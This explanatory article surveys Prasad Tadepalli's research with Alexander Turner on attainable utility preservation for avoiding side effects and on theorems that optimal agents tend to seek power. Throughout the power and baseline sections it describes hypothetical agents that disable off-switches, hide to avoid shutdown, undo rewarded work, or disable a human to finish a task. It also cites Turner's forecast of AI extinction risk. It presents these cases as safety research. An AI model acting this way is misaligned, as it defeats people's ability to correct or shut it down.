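# Prasad Tadepalli's work on avoiding side effects and power-seeking in reinforcement learning agents

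## Prasad Tadepalli's research and the ideas his safety papers rest on

Prasad Tadepalli is a professor of computer science at Oregon State University. He works largely on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Between 2019 and 2022 he co-wrote five papers on AI safety with Alexander Turner, whose PhD he supervised. Three are about how an agent can do its job without damaging things that nobody told it to protect. The other two contain proofs that, under certain conditions, agents tend to gain and keep power, for instance by avoiding shutdown.

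The idea that a capable machine would seek power under most goals predates these papers, but the earlier arguments for it were mostly informal. Turner (2022), in the thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, presents the proofs as the first formal theory of such tendencies. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the central method of the side-effect papers, adjusts its strength automatically while the agent runs, and adds a statistical guarantee on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

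Tadepalli studied electrical engineering in Warangal and computer science in Madras, and received a PhD from Rutgers University in 1990. According to Oregon State University's profile, *Prasad Tadepalli*, he joined the faculty in 1989, has co-authored over a hundred papers and now directs the AI graduate program. Safety is a small part of that work. An old list of students on his university homepage puts Turner under "AI Safety", alongside five others working on translation, image classification, question answering, search and reinforcement learning.

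### The basic concepts, with a factory robot

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers made a mistake in the objective they gave it. Suppose the robot's job is to carry parts to a workbench. A short route takes three steps but knocks over a measuring machine on the first, while a detour takes six steps and touches nothing.

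Researchers describe such a setting as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (where the robot is, where the parts are, whether the machine works), actions, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A reward function gives the agent a number for each state or action. The designers' function here gives 1 when a part reaches the bench and 0 otherwise.

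A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each state. Comparing policies requires a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives *n* steps from now is multiplied by γ<sup>n</sup>. With γ = 0.9, the short route is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 and the detour 0.9⁶ = 0.531, so the optimal policy, the one that no other policy beats, goes through the machine. With γ = 0.99, later rewards count for more and the values are closer, at 0.970 and 0.941, but the short route is still optimal.

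The designers gave the robot no reward for breaking the machine, but they also left out any penalty, so even a tiny gain in speed outweighs the damage. Their reward function is misspecified, meaning that it differs from what they want.

Now take a different reward function, one that pays 1 when the robot measures a part, and suppose that measuring takes one step from where the robot stands. The most it could collect is 0.9. This is its attainable utility, which textbooks call optimal value: the most reward an agent could collect from a given state *s* under a given reward function *R*. In symbols,

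$$V_R^*(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right],$$

where π ranges over policies and the expectation averages over whatever chance there is in the environment. Once the machine lies on the floor, and if nobody repairs it, attainable utility for measuring is 0.

The Q-function likewise gives the reward the agent can expect, but for a single action, assuming it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. Under the measuring reward, the step that topples the machine has a Q-value of 0. Doing nothing for one step, called the no-op, has a Q-value of 0.9² = 0.81, because the robot can still go and measure, one step later. The difference between 0.81 and 0 reflects the damage, which the reward function for carrying parts does not include.

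A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not call for. Many side effects are harmless, such as the wheel marks a robot leaves. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) define a side effect as negative when it lowers what could be achieved under the true reward function, the one the designers intended but failed to specify.

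That definition explains why correcting the robot may come too late. The designers can rewrite the reward function the next morning, but the robot will then pursue the right goal in a factory with no measuring machine. Turner treats the process as a repeated game in which designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, the designers correct it, and so on. A good agent does well over the entire game, so it has to preserve its ability to do well in later rounds.

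Tadepalli's joint papers with Turner on side effects and power-seeking both consider what an agent could achieve under different reward functions. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method in the side-effect papers, penalises an agent for changing its Q-values under extra reward functions, which are often random. The theorems on power measure how much an agent could do from a given state by averaging its attainable utility over many reward functions. Turner is first author on all of these papers.

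| Date | Paper | Other co-authors | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Side effects: the AUP method |
| 2020 | *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* | Neale Ratzlaff | Side effects: AUP in larger environments |
| 2021 | *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* | Logan Smith, Rohin Shah, Andrew Critch | Power: theorems on optimal policies |
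| June 2022 | *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* | Aseem Saxena | Side effects: a formal statement of the problem |
| 2022 | *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* | none | Power: theorems beyond optimal policies |

### Reinforcement learning before the safety papers

Tadepalli had worked with most of this framework for decades, and some of his early research questioned one part of it, the discount rate. In *Model-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Tadepalli and Ok (1998) pointed out that most methods maximise discounted reward, even though the natural target in many domains is average reward per time step.

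Maximising discounted reward and maximising average reward can lead to different choices. Suppose a delivery vehicle can repeat either a short loop that gives a reward of 4 every five steps or a long loop that gives 10 every ten. The long loop has the higher average reward per step, 1 against 0.8. But with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the discounted total is about 5.8 for the short loop and 5.4 for the long one, so an agent maximising discounted reward keeps choosing the short loop. At γ = 0.99, it would choose the long loop. *Hierarchical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* treats the long-run average as the quantity to maximise in work that never ends, such as manufacturing, scheduling or inventory control. Tadepalli and Ok's algorithm, H-learning, learns a model of the environment from experience and uses it to improve the average reward. In a simulation of an automatic guided vehicle,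 it converged faster and more robustly than its discounted counterpart.

Average reward appears again in the safety papers as a limiting case. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ) gives 1, the average reward per step. Turner and colleagues normalise attainable utility this way so that their definitions still work at γ = 1. Any reinforcement learning researcher might have used the same mathematics, since it is common to the field.

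Tadepalli's safety work is more closely related to his research on agents whose reward function changes while the environment stays the same. Natarajan and Tadepalli (2005), in *Dynamic Preferences in Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with several objectives whose numerical weights change over time. A small store of policies may cover the infinitely many possible weightings well, and it did in a network-routing task and a version of the Buridan's ass problem. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treated this method as the existing algorithm for changing weights and extended the approach to neural networks, which the original could not handle.

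*Transfer in Variable-Reward Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Natarajan and colleagues, again including Tadepalli, 2008) made the setting more general. An agent faces a series of problems with the same dynamics but different reward functions, drawn from a fixed distribution, and should learn each new one faster than the last. The agent stores each policy's results separately for each objective. In an earlier version by Mehta and colleagues, the objectives are the gold and wood that a peasant gathers in a simple strategy game and the damage it does to an enemy. If a stored policy averages ρ = (ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃) on these objectives, its average reward under any weights *w* is w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + w₃ρ₃. When new weights arrive, the agent computes this sum for every stored policy, starts from the policy with the highest sum and improves it, and keeps the result only if the gain exceeds a threshold.

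The researchers drew each training weight uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that also divided its work into subtasks, such as "go to this location", learned the test problem very quickly after training on just one earlier weighting. An agent without subtasks did worse at first than it would have with no earlier training.

AUP has the same structure, with a fixed environment and many reward functions, and its usual random version also generates these functions by drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 for each state. Its purpose is different, however. Mehta's agent knows its current weights and is designed for speed, while an AUP agent may have the wrong reward function and must remain able to pursue another. Turner and colleagues cite neither of these works in their 2022 paper, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

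### The assistant that does not know its user's goal

The part of Tadepalli's research with a documented link to the safety papers is about software that helps people. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2007), which he co-authored, models an assistant that watches someone pursue a goal and tries to help without being able to see what the goal is. He also co-authored the longer journal version (Fern and colleagues, 2014).

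In that version, the model is called a hidden-goal MDP. The user and assistant take turns and share the same rewards, and the assistant sees the state of the world and everything the user does. The assistant can also choose to do nothing (a no-op). It infers the user's goal from their actions, assuming that a user with goal *g* picks action *a* in state *s* with probability proportional to exp(K·Q(a, s, g)), where Q is the Q-function for that goal and K sets how close to optimal the user's choices are. Each action the user takes shifts probability towards the goals for which that action would be sensible.

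Finding the best assistant policy is intractable in the worst case, even when actions have no random effects, so the researchers used approximations and tested them on twelve computer science graduate students. In one game, the students walked through a grid of rooms while the assistant opened doors for them. The assistant cut the number of actions they took by slightly over half. Opening doors at random would have cut it by 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have cut it by 78%. In a cooking game with eight recipes, the better of two versions saved about 64%. The method assumes near-optimal users, so a sample of graduate students favors it, although in the door game the savings held at about 50% even when people took poor routes.

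In the cooking game, the assistant could fetch, mix, heat and bake, but the designers foresaw a harmful side effect from pouring ingredients into the bowl, which is irreversible, and removed that action by hand. In the same paper, Fern and colleagues prove that a short-sighted assistant does nearly as well as one that knows the goal, assuming, among other things, that the assistant's actions never hurt the user. The side-effect papers address cases where that assumption fails and nobody has listed the forbidden actions.

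Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of their own model, a game in which a human and a robot share the human's reward function but only the human knows it. They note that Fern and colleagues treat the user as part of the environment, whereas in the game the human is a second decision-maker with a reason to teach. Dylan Hadfield-Menell later co-wrote the first AUP paper. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit the 2014 and 2016 papers together with introducing what researchers now call assistance games.

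The 2022 paper by Turner and colleagues states the side-effect problem as an assistance game, returning to an idea that Tadepalli helped to start. It cites a later formulation by Rohin Shah and colleagues, not the one from Oregon State. Fern's assistant can learn from every move the user makes, but the 2022 agent is in a harder position because it learns nothing about the true reward function until the human reveals it.

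Researchers have since applied assistance games to problems much larger than doors and recipes. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. With its help, a simulated builder finished more of the house in 158 actions than it had alone in about 200. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preferences change from one round to the next, which is close to the situation Natarajan and Tadepalli studied in 2005.

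Tadepalli's own recent work is on a different topic. He co-wrote *Combining Planning and Reinforcement Learning for Solving Relational Multiagent Domains* (Prabhakar, Singh and colleagues, 2025), which uses a planner to break a task into parts and assign them to several agents. The agents then learn their parts by reinforcement learning. In one example, taxis share the job of transporting two passengers. The aim is faster learning and skills that carry over to new tasks.

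### What Tadepalli has said about AI safety

Near the end of an Oregon State University interview, *Applying AI to Real World Problems*, Tadepalli says "AI safety is something I'm passionate about". His examples are surveillance and a world in which anybody can make fake videos. Earlier, asked about the biggest challenges in the field, he talks about programs making decisions that no one can explain, such as refusing someone credit or judging whether a prisoner is safe to release. He does not mention side effects or power-seeking. His remedies are to train students in the ethical and social side of AI (the graduate program requires a course on it) and to rely on professional bodies and conferences devoted to safety. He says that awareness has grown and that he is optimistic.

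In his thesis, Turner estimates a roughly 70% chance that, unless the field changes course, AI that does not share human interests will wipe out humanity within fifty years. In the acknowledgments, he thanks Tadepalli for patient advice and for trusting him to pursue independent research directions "even before their sense was apparent". The forecast is therefore Turner's, and Tadepalli's co-authorship of the theorems does not show that he shares it.

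## Side effects: penalising changes in what an agent could still achieve

An agent using attainable utility preservation (AUP) has to leave intact whatever the true reward function depends on, or a later correction won't work. Designers can't list those things in advance. If they could, they would have included them in the reward function. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) therefore propose preserving the agent's ability to achieve goals in general. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean factory floor, as a broken vase does with every goal that involves the vase. An agent that keeps many arbitrary goals attainable will often keep the true one attainable too, without knowing what it is.

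The argument's weak point is its assumption that attainable utilities under different reward functions often rise and fall together, which Turner and colleagues do not prove. They offer everyday examples (someone who goes hiking will take longer to reach the airport) and one experimental result, that five random auxiliary reward functions were enough to prevent the side effect in a small test environment. They argue that if goals were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random draws to find one that resembled the true objective.

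AUP can also miss the loss of other people's options. Suppose a robot locks a storeroom and keeps the only key. Everyone else loses access to the room, but the robot can still do nearly everything it could do before, so its Q-values barely change. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general criticism that AUP protects the agent's own options. It proposes first limiting harm to the people affected, then letting the agent pursue its objective only within that limit. But someone then has to define harm, a step AUP was meant to avoid.

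### The penalty

The agent has a primary reward function *R*, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary reward functions *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on. It learns a Q-function for each of them. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* adds up how far each auxiliary Q-value lies from its value for the no-op, written ∅:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|$$

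Next, the agent divides this penalty by a scale, which is the sum of the auxiliary Q-values for the no-op. It multiplies the result by a number λ and subtracts it from the primary reward. What it maximises is therefore

$$R - \lambda \times \frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}.$$

In an invented case with two auxiliary reward functions, the Q-values are 10 and 8 if the robot does nothing. If it pushes a crate into a corner, they are 6 and 8, because only the first goal required the crate. The penalty is 4 + 0 = 4 and the scale is 10 + 8 = 18. With λ = 0.67, the deduction is 0.67 × 4/18, or about 0.15. A robot that earns 1 for finishing its task will still push the crate if there is no other way through, but it will take a detour that reduces its reward by less than 0.15.

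Dividing by the scale makes the deduction independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. If all four Q-values were ten times larger, the penalty would be 40 and the scale 180, so the deduction would stay the same.

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is, and Turner and colleagues loosely interpret it as the designer's belief about how wrong *R* might be. In most of their experiments, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can collect no more auxiliary reward. The penalty then equals the scale, so finishing the task is worth 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes. They advise starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

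### Doing nothing as the point of comparison

A penalty for change needs a baseline to measure change against. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as clocks ticking and people moving about, so it has a reason to stop them. If the baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent never acted, the agent can have a reason to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would have dropped it. In the comparison world the vase is broken, so the robot is penalised at every step for as long as the vase is whole, and so it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

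AUP instead compares each action with doing nothing at that same step, a baseline Turner and colleagues call stepwise inaction. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no further penalty to avoid.

Measuring an agent's effects against a baseline of doing nothing assumes that doing nothing is possible and harmless. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. Every action that keeps the car on the road would then count as a large change. They consider designing a safe baseline for such tasks an open problem.

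The stepwise baseline also removes the agent's incentive to clean up after itself in some cases where people would want it to. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, if it can predict the wind. But once it is outside, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

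Krakovna and colleagues recommend returning to a baseline in which the agent never acted. Their method gives the agent a bonus for being able to complete a randomly chosen future task, but counts only tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing from the start. This gives the agent a reason to close the door, but it might again put the rescued vase back unless the reward function keeps rewarding it for the vase being intact. Lindner and colleagues object to relying on this continuing reward. They argue that a large enough reward could outweigh other side effects, that many tasks have no final state to reward, and that an agent still receiving reward has a reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that would let the agent close the door but not put the vase back.

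AUP's other unusual choice is to penalise gains as well as losses in what the agent could achieve. Suppose the robot predicts that its designers will switch it off if it does nothing. Once off, it can achieve nothing under any reward function, so hiding in the factory would raise its attainable utility under almost all of them. A penalty on losses alone would not count this increase, but AUP uses absolute differences, so hiding incurs a large penalty.

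The drawback is that the agent is also penalised for harmless or even welcome changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects. This suits its purpose of teaching agents to be considerate of others, but the argument about hiding implies that it leaves resistance to shutdown unpenalised.

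Even absolute differences can understate the effect of avoiding shutdown if the comparison covers only one step. Suppose the robot has two steps in which to disable its off-switch, and the only auxiliary reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250. Doing nothing has a Q-value of 249, because Q-values assume optimal behaviour afterwards, which here means disabling the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, although the difference between staying on and being off is about 250.

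The remedy is to use a model of the environment. The agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, simulates doing nothing throughout, and compares the utilities attainable at the end of each run. The robot is still on at the end of one run and off at the end of the other, so the comparison captures the full difference.

### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. Each has one side effect to avoid:

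- **Options:** pushing a crate into a corner, where it is stuck for good.
- **Damage:** bumping into a person who paces back and forth.
- **Correction:** disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- **Offset:** rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- **Interference:** stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The researchers used 30 random auxiliary reward functions, with λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996. They then changed one design choice at a time. They also tested a standard agent with no penalty, and an agent using relative reachability, a rival method that Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. Relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had never acted.

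| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Standard agent, no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
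| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The standard agent has no penalty, so it passes Offset and Interference, which test for bad behaviour that a penalty can cause. Most of the other failures follow from the arguments above. The agent with the starting-state baseline stops the pallet, the one with the never-acted baseline puts the vase back, and the one penalised only for losses disables its off-switch. AUP without a model looks only one step ahead. It avoids disabling the off-switch only when λ is above 1, but then it won't finish its other tasks.

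Relative reachability fails Correction because it counts only losses, and Offset because of its baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and also penalised gains, and they mention that Krakovna's team got it to pass Offset by leaving out the discount. The experiment is therefore good evidence for AUP's baseline and for penalising gains, but much weaker evidence that measuring attainable utility is better than measuring reachability. AUP's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, while AUP needs only one Q-function for each auxiliary reward.

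The full AUP agent also planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its environment. Nobody has such a model outside a gridworld, and the version of AUP that works without a model fails the shutdown test.

### SafeLife

The obvious next test was a world too large for tables of Q-values. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, and simple patterns can develop chaotically. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, is a game based on these rules in which an agent moves around creating and destroying cells. Their first agents performed well but caused large side effects.

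In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas in three of the tasks, and for removing red cells in the fourth. Green cells earn it nothing, and disturbing them counts as a side effect. The side-effect score, which the agent never sees, measures how much the arrangement of green cells at the end of an episode differs from what it would have been without the agent.

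Drawing a random number for each state, as in the gridworlds, would be infeasible with billions of states, so the researchers used a neural network to generate a single auxiliary reward function. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the network learned to compress each resulting image of the game to one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The researchers did not choose what this number should represent. The agent then spent a million steps learning the Q-function for this reward, and the remaining 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty. The researchers compared it with an agent trained without a penalty using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training algorithm.

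| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy (build grey cells) | 28% | higher |
| append-spawn (also has sources of random yellow cells) | 39% | 111% |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | lower |
| prune-still-easy (remove red cells) | about 75% | about the same |

AUP's best result, 28% of PPO's side effects, comes from append-still-easy, the only task on which the researchers tuned their settings. When they ran the same settings on that task again as part of a larger sweep, AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects and 98% of PPO's reward. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) gives a possible reason, which is that performance depends a good deal on which random levels the agent trains on.

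The agents were also tested on the same eight levels they had trained on. When every episode used a new level, the best version of AUP had a side-effect score of 3.95, about a fifth lower than PPO's 5.04, with almost the same reward.

A much cruder method, which penalised the agent for any difference between the current cells and the starting ones, did better than expected. On prune-still-easy and append-still, it caused fewer side effects than AUP, though it earned less reward. Nothing in those tasks moves unless the agent moves it, so difference from the start is nearly the same as the side-effect score. On append-spawn, where yellow cells keep appearing by themselves, the agent trained with it wandered about and usually earned no reward. AUP did well on this task, where its approach matters most.

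A short proof shows why AUP leaves the agent more freedom. Suppose the agent can get from one state to another and back with certainty, and the longer of the two trips takes *k* steps. For any reward function that gives between 0 and 1 per step, attainable utility in the two states differs by at most (1 − γ<sup>k</sup>)/(1 − γ). With SafeLife's γ of 0.97 and a trip of three steps, that is 2.9, while an irreversible change could change attainable utility by up to 33. AUP therefore gives the agent only a small penalty for moving a crate that it can put back.

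Adding auxiliary reward functions reduced side effects in the gridworlds but made results worse in SafeLife. Going from one function to four in SafeLife cut the reward from 30.9 to 9.6 and raised the side-effect score from 2.19 to 3.77, and with eight the agent earned almost no reward. Turner and colleagues were surprised and had no explanation. The SafeLife penalty averages over the auxiliary functions, so adding more does not in itself make it larger. As they describe the set-up, though, the network still produced only one number per image in these runs, so the extra functions may have been little more than rescaled copies of the first. If so, the result is poor evidence about the effect of protecting more goals. It does suggest that learning several Q-functions well enough to use them is hard.

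The results were also sensitive to λ. The researchers raised it gradually during training to a final value of 0.1. (SafeLife's formula has no scale term, so this number can't be compared with the 0.67 of the gridworlds.) With a final value of 0.5 the agent earned 12.1 instead of 30.9, and with 5 it stopped moving and earned nothing. If the penalty grows too quickly, the agent has no time to find a careful way of doing the task, and doing nothing is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. Lindner and colleagues expect this problem wherever small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, because a high λ then discourages every action, while a λ low enough to tolerate the noise also permits real damage.

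Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli point out that AUP does not make training itself safe. The penalty shapes the agent's final policy, but the agent can still do a lot of damage while it learns. In SafeLife, the agent had no penalty for the first 1.1 million steps because it was still learning the Q-function that the penalty requires. A factory robot would have to complete this phase in a simulator.

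### Later versions of the penalty

The most direct successor is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which replaces the auxiliary Q-functions with any set of scores for the available actions, such as those from smaller AI models acting as overseers. The penalty still adds up how far each score differs from its value for a cautious default action. After every step, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the designer will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ adjusts. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, one harmful step raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005.

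A gridworld experiment compares the adjustable λ with a fixed one. The agent crosses a board of animals that are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. When both methods were set to cause harm on roughly 22.5% to 23% of steps, the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable λ and 62 with the fixed one. In one winter run, the agent with the fixed λ stood still for up to 33 steps in a row, but it harmed 19 animals, compared with 55 for the agent with the adjustable λ. Because the auxiliary rewards were penalties for harming each species, the experiment tests the choice of λ, not whether random goals protect the true one.

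The adjustment works only if somebody recognises harm soon after it happens, and its guarantee covers only the average rate of harm over a long run. This limits its use for AUP's original purpose, because it offers little protection against a rare catastrophe or a single irreversible mistake that nobody anticipated.

Nayebi (2025) gives AUP a smaller role in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi's agent has five goals in strict order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have low impact, and do the task. AUP supplies the fourth, in a version for agents that can't see the whole state of the world. The penalty is how much the agent, given its beliefs, expects the auxiliary utilities to change compared with a no-op. This no-op is an imaginary action that leaves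 the world exactly as it is, so the method works even when the agent has no real no-op. In a world that changes by itself, however, this comparison would bring back the problem with clocks and conveyor belts.

Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the best policy in a one-step game always waits for the human's decision. This result comes from a separate goal of deference, whereas the hope in the 2019 paper was that the impact penalty alone would lead the agent to accept shutdown.

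Side effects are still common in current systems. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of runs. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous. Rates varied by a factor of 4.7 among models that completed their tasks about equally often. Nobody applied AUP in this test, and it's not clear that it would have helped with all the errors. For example, an agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person has done something serious and irreversible, but it can still do almost everything it could do before.

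## Power: what is proved about optimal policies

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Primates evolved that drive, but AI systems did not evolve, so on this view they have no survival instinct and will serve whatever goals people give them.

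The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in an online exchange, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If that chance is 1%, the robot delivers the coffee 99% of the time without pressing the button and every time if it does press it. The optimal policy is to press it, although nobody gave the robot a wish to survive. (If pressing takes a step, the robot also has to be patient. With γ = 0.98, one step of delay costs more than the 1% risk.)

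Zador objected that this was an unusual case, because attacking people is dangerous for a robot and would rarely be its best plan. LeCun argued that designers would have to be stupid to leave out safeguards, and could add new terms to the objective when something went wrong. Russell answered that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives, such as maximising clicks on social media.

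One example can't show whether such behaviour is typical, so in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) kept the environment fixed and asked what is optimal under most of the reward functions an agent could have. They found that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make power-seeking optimal for most reward functions, even if the agent has no human-like instincts. This answers Zador's objection more than LeCun's, since we can't infer from a count of reward functions which one the designers will choose.

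### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money gives a person power in this sense, and someone in handcuffs has little of it. Attainable utility already measures how well an agent could do under one reward function, so they average it over many:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

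Here 𝒟 is a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent is already in that state and can't change its reward. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is in a state it can never leave. It receives the same reward *r* at every step, so its attainable utility is *r*/(1 − γ). Subtracting *r* leaves γ*r*/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *r*. The average of *r* is 1/2, so the state has POWER 1/2.

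Now suppose the agent can either stay where it is or move to another state and stay there. It will settle wherever the reward is higher, and the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 is 2/3 on average, so the POWER is 2/3. With *n* states to settle in, the POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1). The second state therefore adds 1/6, while the tenth adds less than 1/100.

An option adds less to POWER if the agent can't use it all the time. In another of the paper's examples, the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, but after each visit it has to come straight back. For a very far-sighted agent, the POWER of this position is 7/12, between 1/2 and 2/3.

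POWER assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every reward function. By that standard, anyone has the power to win the lottery, because the best policy is to buy the winning ticket. An appendix to the paper defines a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows. In an example with five end states, an agent that acts at random scores 1/2 on this measure. It scores 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the end states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five. The main theorems use the original definition.

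### What "most reward functions" means

Which state has more POWER depends on the distribution 𝒟. If only being switched off ever earned reward, the off state would have the most POWER. There is also always some reward function that makes dying optimal. Any general claim therefore has to be about most reward functions, but there are infinitely many of them, so "most" can't be defined by a simple count.

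Turner and colleagues sort reward functions into orbits. An orbit contains every version of a reward function that can be made by swapping which states get which rewards. An inequality holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many versions satisfy it as satisfy its reverse. The same definition works for distributions over reward functions, so they can compare the POWER of two states without settling on one distribution.

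Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If the player goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can end up with a cherry or an apple. Assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes gives an orbit with six versions:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
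|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Death is best in two versions and survival in four. The proofs generalise this count. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns any version where death is best into one where survival is best. Different starting versions always give different results, so at least as many versions favour survival as favour death. The argument doesn't work in reverse, because where the apple is best, the same swap leaves it best. With 100 end states and 100 different utilities, death would be best in only one version in 100.

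This count weights every version equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be more likely in practice, because designers usually try to write a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

### From more options to avoiding shutdown

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite Markov decision processes where the agent can see the whole state. They compare sets of options, where an option is a record of how often a policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. One set contains a copy of another if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one.

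Proposition 6.9 is about a choice between two actions. Suppose the options that remain after action *a* contain a copy of those that remain after action *b*. Then two things hold at every discount rate:

- *a* tends to lead to more POWER, provided that the agent can't get back to its starting state after *b*.
- *a* tends to be optimal, provided that taking *a* or *b* is the agent's only way to the states that lie beyond them.

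On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner gave the example of a shopper who can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get lost. After the insult, the shopper can still do everything except get a lift, so for most shopping lists it's better to stay on good terms. Turner called the requirement "pretty delicate" because the two sets have to match exactly. He suspected that a near match would give a slightly weaker conclusion, but had not proved it.

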